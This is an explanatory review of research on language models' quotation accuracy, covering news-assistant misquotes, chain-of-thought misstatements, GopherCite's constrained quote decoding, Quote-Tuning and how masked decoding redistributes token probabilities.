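Chen and Ou also trained a small model, Breeze-7B, on 582 example interviews with finished plans. This raised the share of its quotations that were verbatim from 25.0% to 81.0%. Both figures come from runs with constrained decoding, which enforced the output's format but didn't restrict the text inside the quotation field. Without the constraint, 21 of the trained model's 24 quotations (87.5%) were verbatim. Training can evidently make exact copying much more likely, though about one quotation in eight was still wrong.

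### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), the study behind the error toolkit in the first section, tested free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on ordinary news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists checked the wording and speaker of any direct quotes against the sources the assistants had cited.

Of the 2,709 answers to the main set of questions, 1,053 contained a direct quote. The journalists found significant problems with the quotes in 12% of those. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. The overall figure implies a combined rate of around 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

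Some of the errors changed the substance of what people had said. Perplexity quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "remain unmet" by Türkiye, when it had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotes under the heading "Key Quotes". One changed a union leader's words from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". The other, attributed to a city council spokesperson, appears to have been made up. The EBU and BBC don't give separate rates for altered, invented and misattributed quotes.

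This appears to be the newest round. The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) press release (2025). But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relies on the 2025 results, repeating the headline figure that 45% of answers had a significant issue. That figure includes missing context, poor sourcing and outdated facts, so it is a poor measure of how accurately the assistants quote.

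The products have changed since the test, in which ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, both much older than the main models in the clinical study. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions with any significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier BBC round to 37% about six months later, which is some evidence of improvement. However, the methods differed slightly between the rounds, and the comparison doesn't separate quotation errors from other issues.

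### Why the rates can't be pooled

The three studies count different things:

| | Clinical guidelines | Parent interviews | News assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each citation or claim | Each quotation | Each answer with a direct quote |
| Source text | In the model's context | In the model's context | Whatever the assistant cited |
| Instruction on wording | Copy verbatim | Use the parent's own words | None beyond an ordinary news question |
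| Who checked | Software | Software | Journalists |
| What failed | No match under any of the three rules | No match after standardizing characters and removing spaces | A significant error in wording or speaker |

Counting errors per answer instead of per quote can by itself make a large difference. If every answer contained three quotes and each had an independent 96% chance of being accurate, about 12% of answers would contain at least one bad quote. The broadcasters' threshold can lower their error rate, because a journalist could rate a slightly altered quote as a minor issue and so leave it out of the 12%, while the same alteration would count as a failure in the interview study.

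The journalists could also catch errors that the software would have accepted, such as the minister's words that ChatGPT credited to Zelensky.

A pooled average of the studies would mostly reflect their sizes. GPT-5.4 produced 960 citations in the clinical test and 32 quotations in the interviews. Together, 95.8% were verbatim, even though more than half of the interview quotations were not. That average wouldn't describe accuracy in either a hospital with a well-written prompt or a school with a loose one.

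The clinical result is the best guide to how accurately a recent model can quote when it is given the source and told to quote exactly. A newsroom or law firm that wants its own error rate would need to test the model it uses on its own documents and prompts, and to score whether quotes support the claims separately from whether the wording is exact. Support still needs to be checked when a system enforces exact wording. GopherCite, an earlier question-answering model, did this, and its developers still had people rate whether its quotes supported its answers.

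## Experiments on misquotation during chain-of-thought

It remains untested whether chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its final answer, makes invented quotations more likely. It could, because the model's own notes join the source text in its context. The most closely related experiments don't support this idea, but none of them compared a model's quotations with and without reasoning. In a test of citations, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made fewer unsupported statements when they reasoned first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made about as many either way.

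A direct test would give one model the same documents and the same instruction to quote, switch reasoning on and off, and search the source for every quote. Two studies from earlier sections come close. *When Copying Is Hard*, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't vary reasoning in its main experiments. The clinical test, by a different group (also Zhang and colleagues), ran only one model without reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning mode to compare. Its citations passed the verbatim check 66.2% of the time, only slightly less often than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an allowance of 16,384 tokens for reasoning. Comparing two different models can't measure the effect of reasoning, but Haiku's result shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee accurate copying.

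### Explanations that misstated a short passage

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) describes an early experiment that came close to testing quotation. It studied four models that predate today's reasoning models. To get explanations from such models, researchers put worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, an answer and an explanation, and the models imitated them.

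One set of 250 questions used short artificial passages. A typical passage contained the sentences "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", and similar sentences about other people. Asked who hangs out with a student, the model should answer "Mary" and explain that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. A correct explanation consisted of two sentences copied from the passage and joined by "and". Software split each explanation in two and checked that both halves exactly matched sentences in the passage.

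Ye and Durrett tried putting the explanation before the answer, which is chain-of-thought, and after it:

| Model | Right answers, no explanation | Right answers, explanation first | Misstated passage, explanation first | Misstated passage, explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5% | 29.6% | 22.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 | 49.5% | 47.1% | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| InstructGPT | 54.8% | 58.5% | 27.2% | 48.4% |
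| text-davinci-002 | 72.0% | 86.9% | 8.4% | 16.8% |

(The figures for right answers average several sets of worked examples, while the misstatement figures come from one set.)

All four models misstated the passage less often when they explained first. Even text-davinci-002, the best of them, got 21 of 250 explanations wrong when it explained first and 42 when it answered first. This is probably because a model that has already answered will write whatever explanation fits its answer. When InstructGPT explained afterwards, its explanations logically supported its answers 95.2% of the time but matched the passage only 51.6% of the time. Similarly, a model that had already told a user that the trial drug works might support this with the misquotation "we found evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure".

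Ye and Durrett also checked InstructGPT's explanations by hand on harder questions, which came with two relevant paragraphs and two decoys. InstructGPT misstated the text in 20.4% of explanations written before the answer and 30.8% of those written after it. In one case, the relevant paragraph gave 24 volumes for the manga series *Seito Shokun!*, and a decoy gave 64 for another title. InstructGPT wrote that *Seito Shokun!* had 64 chapters, a splice of the kind described in the first section.

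These results show that a model justifies an answer from a text more accurately when it writes the justification before the answer. They can't show whether reasoning increases misstatement overall, because a model that answers with a single name has written nothing about the passage that could be wrong.

### Invented facts in a problem the model could reread

Newer models, trained specifically to reason, also misstate information in their prompts. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested six of them on graph coloring. In one version of the puzzle, eight people are going to a party, each in a shirt of one of four colors, and no two friends may wear the same color. The prompt lists every friendship, and the model must work out whether a solution exists. Another version presents the same puzzle as a graph,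 with numbered points for people and connections for friendships.

The most common error was to call a solvable puzzle impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg used software to search the models' reasoning for friendships or connections that the prompt didn't list, then reviewed the apparent inventions by hand. They used the explanation that came with the answer when a developer hid the reasoning, provided the explanation had enough detail. Every model they could check invented some connections.

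DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared the mathematical version impossible 39 times in 1,530 attempts at solvable puzzles. In 33 of those cases, it had invented connections that would have made its answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same in 15 of its 16 such errors on the friendship version, but Grok 3 Mini, at its low reasoning setting, did so in only 17 of 143 on the mathematical version. These fractions cover only wrong answers, which were rare for some models, so they don't measure how often models invent facts overall.

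Heyman and Zylberberg tested whether invented friendships cause wrong answers or only accompany them. They generated 400 solvable puzzles that would become impossible if the last two people on the list, George and Heather, were friends. Models invented this friendship more often than any other. Nearly all the models made more errors on these puzzles than on 400 others with the same numbers of friendships, which is good evidence that the inventions cause wrong answers.

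The experiment had no condition without reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning caused the inventions. Models gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned more. At their highest reasoning settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts each at the mathematical version.

Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may have trouble distinguishing information in the prompt from the less reliable information in their own reasoning. They propose marking prompt tokens and reasoning tokens differently inside the model, but they tested neither the explanation nor the fix. If they are right, a model might also misquote a source by attributing to it a sentence from the model's own reasoning.

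### The same models with and without reasoning

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It is a benchmark of questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, in which models had to cite a source for each factual claim. After the first answer, another model wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation contained three answers. A judge model then looked up the sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source didn't fully support the claim. For programming questions, it counted a whole answer as hallucinated if the answer contained invented packages or functions.

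The table compares three models with reasoning off and on, all without web search. The first two numeric columns give hallucination rates across all three answers, and the last gives the number of incorrect references in first answers to research questions.

| Model | Average of four subjects | Research questions | Incorrect references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% → 64.8% | 91.1% → 87.3% | 299 → 223 |
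| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% → 53.8% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 166 → 152 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% → 76.8% | 90.1% → 88.6% | 331 → 433 |

DeepSeek's incorrect references rose from 331 to 433 with reasoning, but this doesn't show that reasoning made it less accurate, because Fan and colleagues don't give the total number of references behind either count. The count would rise by the same amount if DeepSeek cited 31% more references when it reasoned and got the same share wrong. Models can cite more references when they reason. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references with reasoning off and 920 at the highest setting, while its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%.

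DeepSeek's hallucination rate on the research questions fell slightly, even though its count of incorrect references rose. The rate also covers claims with a real reference that doesn't support them, so DeepSeek's references could have become less reliable while its descriptions of sources improved. Its average across the four subjects rose only because of programming, where the rate went from 67.8% to 74.6% and the judge wasn't checking citations. In the other three subjects, the rate fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points, too little to mean much when the judge agreed with human annotators on only 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

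The benefit for OpenAI's models was uneven too. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on medical guidelines with reasoning on, and more reasoning effort didn't reliably help. On legal questions, its rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels.

There are two reasons not to apply these rates to quotations. First, the models were working from memory, whereas a model quoting a supplied document has the right words in its context. Second, Fan and colleagues describe their benchmark as requiring verbatim source quotations, but the instruction they publish calls for inline citations, and their judging prompt for legal claims allows equivalent paraphrases. A model could put quotation marks around a paraphrase, such as "we found no evidence that the drug reduces blood pressure", and still pass.

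### How reasoning could spoil a quotation

A model can misquote a source when an invented premise in its reasoning survives into the answer. If its notes wrongly record that a trial found lower blood pressure, the model might produce a quotation to match. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether false premises persist, although not with quotations. They took correct reasoning from nine open models, cut it off at one of five points, and altered it in one of seven ways. Each model then continued from its own altered reasoning eight times.

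One alteration inserted a false mathematical fact. When the false fact was about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. Most models reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations on nearly every problem, regardless of the alteration. The smallest model recovered least often, and early alterations generally did more damage than late ones.

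This is encouraging, but the test favored recovery, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved. Mathematical errors also tend to become apparent when a later step doesn't work out. If a model's notes had "reduces" where the trial report has "lowers", no later step would fail, so the model would have to reread the source to notice.

HalluHard provides some evidence that incorrect references persist within a conversation. Between 3.7% and 20.5% of those in first answers to research questions reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, though a model could also make the same mistake twice from memory. Reasoning had no consistent effect on the repeated share, which rose from 5.4% to 9.4% for GPT-5 but fell from 20.5% to 12.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.3% to 3.7% for DeepSeek. All of these references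 were in answers visible to the user, so the figures don't measure how often an error passes from hidden reasoning into an answer.

A second possibility is that the model copies its own paraphrase. Suppose it writes during its reasoning that there is "no evidence that the drug reduces blood pressure", and later tries to quote the report. The words "no evidence that the drug" occur twice in its context, followed by "lowers" in the report and "reduces" in the paraphrase. A model that copies by matching the last few words could continue from either. Zhang and colleagues found that copying errors occur where the correct token and the next most likely one have similar scores, so even a small boost from the paraphrase might be enough to cause an error. If Edwards's account is right, something similar happened at Ars Technica, except that the paraphrase was in a reporter's notes.

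No experiment has directly tested misquotation during chain-of-thought. Von Recum and colleagues altered models' reasoning in several ways, and paraphrasing it reduced the number of right answers more consistently than any other alteration. But they didn't paraphrase a source, and they scored only final answers, not quotations. They attribute the harm to a loss of doubt. Normally about 15% of sentences in the reasoning express doubt about earlier work, with phrases such as "let me check", but only about 8% did after the paraphrase. Their method would work well for testing quotation. Researchers could plant a paraphrase of the source in a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and check whether its final quote has the source's wording or the paraphrase's.

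Worked examples in the prompt could also introduce wrong words into a quotation. A prompt might demonstrate quotation with a different trial, whose report says "the drug lowers blood pressure in older patients". A model quoting the first trial could then follow "the drug lowers blood pressure" with "in older patients", because that continuation is also in its context. The risk should grow with the number of examples and their similarity to the real task.

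Such leakage could have occurred in Ye and Durrett's experiments, because their prompts for the artificial passages contained sixteen worked examples in the same style as the test question. Their software would have marked a sentence copied from one of these examples as a misstatement, but they don't report where the wrong sentences came from. Leakage can't explain the invented friendships in the coloring puzzles, because Heyman and Zylberberg's prompt contained no other puzzle, only a sample of the answer format. Current reasoning models don't need worked examples to reason, so this danger comes from how people write prompts, not from chain-of-thought itself. One proposed remedy, forbidding the model to repeat text from the prompt, would also forbid accurate quotes.

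### Copying the quotes out first

Prompt writers often ask the model to copy the relevant passages from the document before it reasons from them and answers. At that point, the model hasn't yet written a paraphrase that it could reproduce instead of the source's wording, or an answer that the quotes must support. Software can also check the passages before the reasoning starts. This order doesn't remove the risk from worked examples, which are in the context from the beginning.

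Ye and Durrett again provide the best measurement of the benefit, because the explanations for their artificial passages were little more than copied sentences. Copying them before answering raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.0% to 86.9%, but InstructGPT gained only 3.7 points, and the two weaker models got worse. The technique probably helps only if the model can already select and copy sentences fairly well. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of quoting from that of reasoning, because the copied sentences served as both. Separating them would require comparing a model that quotes before reasoning with one that quotes afterward.

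Checking the copied sentences brought a larger gain, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers to each question in order and accepted the first whose explanation matched the passage. The model gave its explanation after its answer, so the gain came from the check rather than from quoting first.

Quoting first might also help with the unsupported details in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, where the models wrote each claim before attaching a quote. A model that has already written the quote might limit its claim to what the quote supports. Nobody has tested that order on the clinical questions, and the models may already have picked out passages during their reasoning.

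A badly chosen extract can itself cause harm. If the model begins by copying only "the drug lowers blood pressure" from the trial report, all its later reasoning starts from a false premise. Von Recum and colleagues saw greater damage from early alterations, which suggests that an error at this stage is particularly harmful. Asking for whole sentences would avoid this particular mistake. The final answer still needs its own check because the model has to write the words again and can get them wrong.

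## GopherCite: quotes enforced during generation

A copy constraint keeps words that don't match the source out of a quote as the model generates it. In March 2022 the AI company DeepMind announced GopherCite, a question-answering system that combined such a constraint with a fixed quote format and training on human judgments. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the design in enough detail to show what the constraint guarantees and what it leaves to the model.

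Researchers built GopherCite from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They wanted quotes partly to help the people who rated the model's answers during training, since a rater can't tell whether an answer on an unfamiliar subject is true just by reading it. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers, explained in the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (AXRP, 2022) that raters need information they can trust, so that they only have to check whether the answer agrees with it.

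### The format and its seven states

GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search and gives the model text from the pages it finds. The model then writes a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page, in that order. It puts the claim in angle brackets, the title in round brackets and the quote in square brackets, with percent signs at the boundaries. For the drug trial, the claim might be "It raises heart rate", the title "Trial report" and the quote "the drug raises heart rate".

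A small program follows the text as the model writes. It is always in one of seven states, and the markers move it from one to the next:

| State | What the model has just written | What it may write next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Nothing yet | Anything |
| 2. Within the claim | The marker that opens a claim | Anything |
| 3. Claim ended | The marker that closes the claim | Only the start of a title |
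| 4. Within the title | The marker that opens a title | Only the exact title of a document in the context |
| 5. Title ended | The marker that closes the title | Only the start of a quote |
| 6. Within the quote | The marker that opens a quote | Only source text, or the marker that closes the quote |
| 7. Quote ended | The marker that closes the quote | Anything, including a new claim |

The claim can therefore contain any words. In the title and the quote, the program blocks every forbidden token. If the model slightly preferred "reduces" to "lowers" while quoting the trial report, the program would block "reduces", which isn't in the report, and the model would write "lowers".

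Putting the claim first lets a developer supply a claim and have the model find a quote for it. But Ye and Durrett's models misstated passages more often when they had already given an answer. A copy constraint would prevent the misstatements, but the model could still choose a poor passage. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that the training rewarded the model for producing convincing evidence for whatever it had just answered. Irving replied that the model reads the document before it answers, so the developers at least know which document it had. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quote is the real reason for the answer.

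### Can the model join two fragments?

The constraint rules out words that aren't in the source, but it may not rule out splices. According to one line of the paper's appendix, the model may, within a quote, write a token that begins a new quote, continues the current one or ends it, and any token in the documents can begin a new quote.

On a strict reading, a new quote can begin only right after the opening marker. The model picks a starting point in the source, copies from there word by word and then stops, so every quote is one unbroken passage.

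Read loosely, the constraint allows a new quote to begin at any point inside the same pair of brackets. The model could write "the drug lowers", jump ahead in the report and continue with "heart rate". Every word of "the drug lowers heart rate" would come from the source, but the sentence states the opposite of what the researchers found. Because a new quote can begin with a single token, the model could even jump after every word, and the constraint would only limit its vocabulary. The model could then form "we found evidence that the drug raises blood pressure" from the trial sentence alone, and almost any sentence made of common words from a web page several thousand tokens long.

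The wording leaves this open, and other parts of the paper point both ways. The same appendix says that the program blocks tokens that don't occur "as a contiguous subsequence" in the documents, and the main text promises verbatim quotes. Both suggest the strict reading. But the examples that the researchers wrote to teach Gopher the format contain quotes with gaps. In one, the source describes what a balance sheet shows and, two sentences later, says that "this statement" best demonstrates the basic accounting equation. The example turns this into "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". That splice is fair and marks its gap, but a model could imitate it only if the program allowed a jump in the middle of a quote. (It would also have to allow the dots.)

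The appendix also doesn't specify that the quote must come from the document named in the title. If the context contains several documents, a program that accepts text from any of them would let the model put the wrong title on a quote. GopherCite avoided this when answering questions by including only one document in the context per attempt.

A strict constraint has to track the quote's current position in the source text. The next section explains how software can do this quickly and how blocking some tokens distorts the probabilities of the others.

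Current models splice quotes when nothing prevents it. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to collect evidence from web pages about which hospitals use which software. They prompted the model to copy one contiguous passage from the page, but did not enforce this with a constraint. In about one in eleven quotes, the model joined two real pieces of text and dropped the few characters between them, such as those between a testimonial and the line naming the speaker.

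Duran and colleagues repair such quotes automatically. If at least 75% of a quote's characters match the page but not as one continuous passage, software replaces the quote with the page's text from the first matching piece to the last. The model then reads the whole page to check that the page supports the claim. The repair would change "the drug lowers heart rate" to "the drug lowers blood pressure but the drug raises heart rate". This restores the finding on heart rate but still omits "we found no evidence that", so a reader would depend on the model's check to catch the error about blood pressure.

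### No claim without a quote

Once the model finishes a claim, it has to name a document and quote from it. The format has no way to mark a claim as unsupported. If the model claimed that the trial drug was safe during pregnancy, it would have to quote a passage from the report, even though none is relevant.

In one such example from Menick and colleagues, a user asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted several lines of the lyrics. The lines were real, but none of them contains a date to support the answer.

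Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. They marked the answer about the pubs as plausible but not supported. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, which contains factual queries that people typed into Google, and ELI5, which contains requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

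A system that forces every answer to include a quote also needs a way to decline to answer. GopherCite deals with unsupported claims after the model writes an answer, using a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. If the reward model gives the answer too low a score, the system replaces it with "I don't know". When the system attempted only about 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were both plausible and supported rose from 80% to over 90% on NaturalQuestions, and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5.

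### How much the constraint contributed

Gopher struggled to copy longer quotes exactly when given only a few examples in the prompt, so the researchers used the constraint to help produce the first training data. Raters picked out the good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 5,000 of them. After this brief training, the model quoted verbatim about 75% of the time without the constraint.

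That still leaves an error in one quote out of four. Most models in the clinical test did far better with only an instruction. But models still copy long passages unreliably enough that Zhang and colleagues, in *When Copying Is Hard*, treat exact copying as a problem for software to control during decoding.

The experiments don't isolate the constraint's effect on the quality of the evidence. The closest comparison used Gopher before fine-tuning, with examples in the prompt. In one version, the model wrote both the answer and the quote under the constraint. Raters found 20.7% of its answers to 121 ELI5 questions plausible and supported. In the other version, the model wrote only the answer, and software then searched the page for the sentences that best matched it. That version scored 42.1%.

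Both versions showed raters genuine source text, so accurate wording can't explain the gap. Nor can the gap establish that constrained quotes are worse evidence, because the versions differed in several other ways:

- The models followed different prompts and so gave different answers. The score requires an answer to be plausible as well as supported, so a worse answer would lower it even with a good quote.
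- The matching version drew eight answers per question, each based on a different search result, and kept the one with the second-highest overlap between answer and evidence. The researchers chose this rule because it scored best in development. They describe no such selection for the constrained version.
- The matched evidence always ran to two sentences more than the answer, which gave raters more to work with.

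The gap was also much smaller, and within the margin of error, when raters compared each version's answers with popular human answers from Reddit. They preferred the constrained version 30.4% of the time and the matching version 35.8%, counting ties as half. A clean test would start from the same answers and change only how the system obtained the quotes.

Later training made a clearer difference. With reranking, the model writes many answers to a question and the system shows the one that the reward model scores highest. With reinforcement learning, the researchers adjust the model itself so that its answers score higher. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

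| | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points. Reranking added between 14 and 30 points, and reinforcement learning about 10 for first answers. The best result on NaturalQuestions came close to the 83.5% that raters gave to answers and evidence selected by people. With reranking, reinforcement learning did slightly worse there than fine-tuning, possibly because it made the model's answers less varied, leaving fewer good alternatives.

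These methods improve the choice of passage, which a rule requiring verbatim quotes can't do. But the reward model and the raters, like the judge in the clinical test, had no access to the text around a quote. They would probably give the claim that the trial drug works a higher score with the quote "the drug lowers blood pressure" than with the full quote, which contradicts the claim. Training on such scores could therefore encourage misleading cuts, and we can't tell from the ratings whether it did.

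During reinforcement learning, the researchers also lowered an answer's score if they couldn't parse its format, if its title didn't match a document in the prompt, or if its claim or quote was empty. They did the same if the quote was very short or differed from the source in more than capitalization. According to the paper, these penalties were necessary "even with constrained sampling" because the constraint was a prototype and lacked some features. So although the design guaranteed verbatim quotes, the software could still let a wrong quote through. Searching the source for each finished quote would have caught these errors.

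DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, is a chatbot that searches the web and avoids the problem by not having the model write quotes. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Software cuts a fragment of up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google returns, adds it to the model's context and displays the same fragment beside the answer, so the model never copies the quote and can't alter it. Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported. This figure isn't directly comparable with GopherCite's results, because Sparrow used a different base model and answered questions within conversations. However, the search engine picks the passage before the model has answered. A cut in the wrong place could also remove "we found no evidence that" from the start of the trial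 sentence.

### Accurate quotes for false answers

GopherCite did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. When a user asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a passage that identified "it gives you wings" as the drink's slogan. Raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported, even though it didn't mention that the words were a slogan.

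Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to these questions plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative, compared with 21.2% for Gopher without quotes. On truthfulness alone, Gopher did better, scoring 31.0% to GopherCite's 22.4%. This is probably because Gopher dodged more questions, and the test counts "I don't know" as truthful.

Requiring a quote causes part of the problem. Hardly any web pages deny that Red Bull gives people wings, so a model that has to quote something has nothing to quote for the correct answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because it found a page debunking the myth. Menick and colleagues give another claim that no short quote can support: "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To prove it from a document, a model would need to list the occupation of every president.

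In their announcement of GopherCite, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) conclude that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit false answers, so it can't show how often supported claims are false for ordinary questions. Irving told AXRP that the team hadn't made a good estimate of that, but thought it was quite infrequent. He also said that one quote was never supposed to be enough. The plan was for models to give several quotes and to challenge each other's quotes with their own. In the trial example, a second model could challenge "the drug lowers blood pressure" by quoting the five words before it.

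### Rewarding quotes instead of enforcing them

GopherCite's constraint works only when the source document is in the model's context. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024, published in conference proceedings in 2025), Zhang, Marone and colleagues instead trained models to repeat Wikipedia text from memory. Their method, Quote-Tuning, makes verbatim quotes more likely but doesn't prevent the model from writing inaccurate ones. This group is different from those that ran the copying experiments and the clinical test.

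For each of 20,000 questions, the model wrote 32 answers. Software scored each answer by the share of all its 25-character runs that appear in Wikipedia, then paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. The researchers trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

For Llama 2, a small open model, the average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on NaturalQuestions and from 26.8% to 41.4% on ELI5. When a version without chat training continued passages from Wikipedia, the score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The relative increases were about 55% to 130%. Three other models gained 30% to 50% on NaturalQuestions. Even after training, around half of the runs in Llama 2's text matched nothing in Wikipedia.

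"Quoting" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere, because the score measures overlap whether or not the model presents the words as a quotation. Readers therefore can't tell which parts come from Wikipedia unless software highlights them. The method makes familiar wording more common but doesn't make a passage in quotation marks trustworthy.

Small changes to short passages lower the score sharply. If the trial report were the reference text, "the drug lowers blood pressure" would have 30 characters and so six runs of 25, all of which would match. If "lowers" were changed to "reduces", no run would match, and the splice "the drug lowers heart rate" would also score zero. Joins between longer passages lower the score much less. An answer made of two 200-character passages from different articles would score about 94%, because only 24 of its 376 runs would cross the join. Zhang and colleagues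 acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones.

Quote-Tuning raised the share of Llama 2's answers on TruthfulQA that were both truthful and informative from 46.6% to 51.5%, as judged by fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. When asked who said that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results, the original model replied that people often attribute this to Albert Einstein. The trained model added that it is unclear whether he ever said or wrote it.

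The same kind of training can encourage copying from a supplied document. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models write answers that reused as much of the document's wording as possible, then trained models to prefer these to ordinary answers. With only 365 training samples, their models beat the best rival methods by 12.2 to 24.5 points on FaithEval, a test with documents that contradict common knowledge. However, 241 of those samples came from FaithEval. The researchers excluded them from the test, but their models had still been trained on the same kind of question, which may account for part of the lead.

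Long and colleagues measure copying by coverage and density. Coverage is the share of an answer's tokens that belong to copied fragments. "The drug lowers heart rate", a splice of two fragments, has 100% coverage, the same as the genuine quote "the drug raises heart rate". Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the answer. The splice, with fragments of three and two words, has a density of (9 + 4) / 5 = 2.6, while the genuine quote has a density of 25 / 5 = 5. Rewarding density can make splices less likely, but only a strict constraint or a later check can exclude them.

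## How copy-constrained decoding works and where it fails

A strict copy constraint rules out altered and invented words, but the model still decides where a quote starts and stops. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang et al., October 2026) tested a hard mask of this kind on three small models. The models reproduced the requested passage exactly 51.6% of the time with it and 51.9% without it.

### The algorithm

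The software keeps a list of the places in the source where the quote so far could end. A quote can start anywhere, so at first every word of the source is allowed. The software then repeats five steps:

1. Look up the token that follows each place on the list. Only these tokens and the mark that closes the quote are allowed.
2. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
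4. Draw the next token from the new probabilities.
5. If that token closes the quote, stop. Otherwise, drop the places where the source continues differently, move the others forward by one token, and return to step 1.

Step 3 is called renormalization. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) combines steps 2 and 3 in one formula, which changes an allowed token's probability from p to p/Z, where Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens.

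Suppose the source is the trial sentence "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure but the drug raises heart rate", with its words numbered from 1 to 16. If the model starts its quote with "the", that word could be word 6 or word 12 of the source. Both are followed by "drug", so the next token has to be "drug" or the closing quotation mark. After "the drug", the model could be at word 7 or word 13, and the source continues with "lowers" or "raises".

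At this point the model might strongly favor a synonym. In this invented example, it gives the closing mark almost no probability:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reduces" | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| "lowers" | 0.20 | Yes | 0.91 |
| "raises" | 0.02 | Yes | 0.09 |
| All others | 0.08 | No | 0 |

Here Z is 0.22, so "lowers" gets 0.20/0.22 and "raises" gets 0.02/0.22. Masking keeps their ratio at ten to one but makes both about 4.5 times as likely. At temperature 0, the software would pick "lowers". With random sampling, about one quote in eleven would continue with "raises", which had a probability of 2% before masking.

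The list depends on the whole quote so far, not just its last few words. If the model had started with "that the drug", only word 7 would be on the list and the constraint would forbid "raises". A strict constraint therefore prevents the model from slipping from one finding to the other, as an unconstrained model can.

Once the quote so far matches only one place in the source, the model can only write the next source word or close the quote. In ordinary prose, a few words are usually enough to narrow the match to one place, so the model chooses little beyond the opening words and where to stop.

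### When the only allowed word is an unlikely one

The mask ignores how improbable an allowed word is. Suppose a model has just written that the trial drug raises heart rate, and it starts a quote with "we found". It gives "that" a probability of 0.95, as if the source said "we found that the drug raises heart rate". But in the source, "we found" is followed only by "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.001 and the closing quotation mark 0.004.

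After masking, the closing quotation mark has a probability of 0.80 and "no" has 0.20, so four times out of five the quote is just "we found". Otherwise it continues with "no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure", which is about the wrong finding. Both quotes are verbatim, but neither supports the claim. Setting a minimum length to prevent two-word quotes would force the model to write "no" every time.

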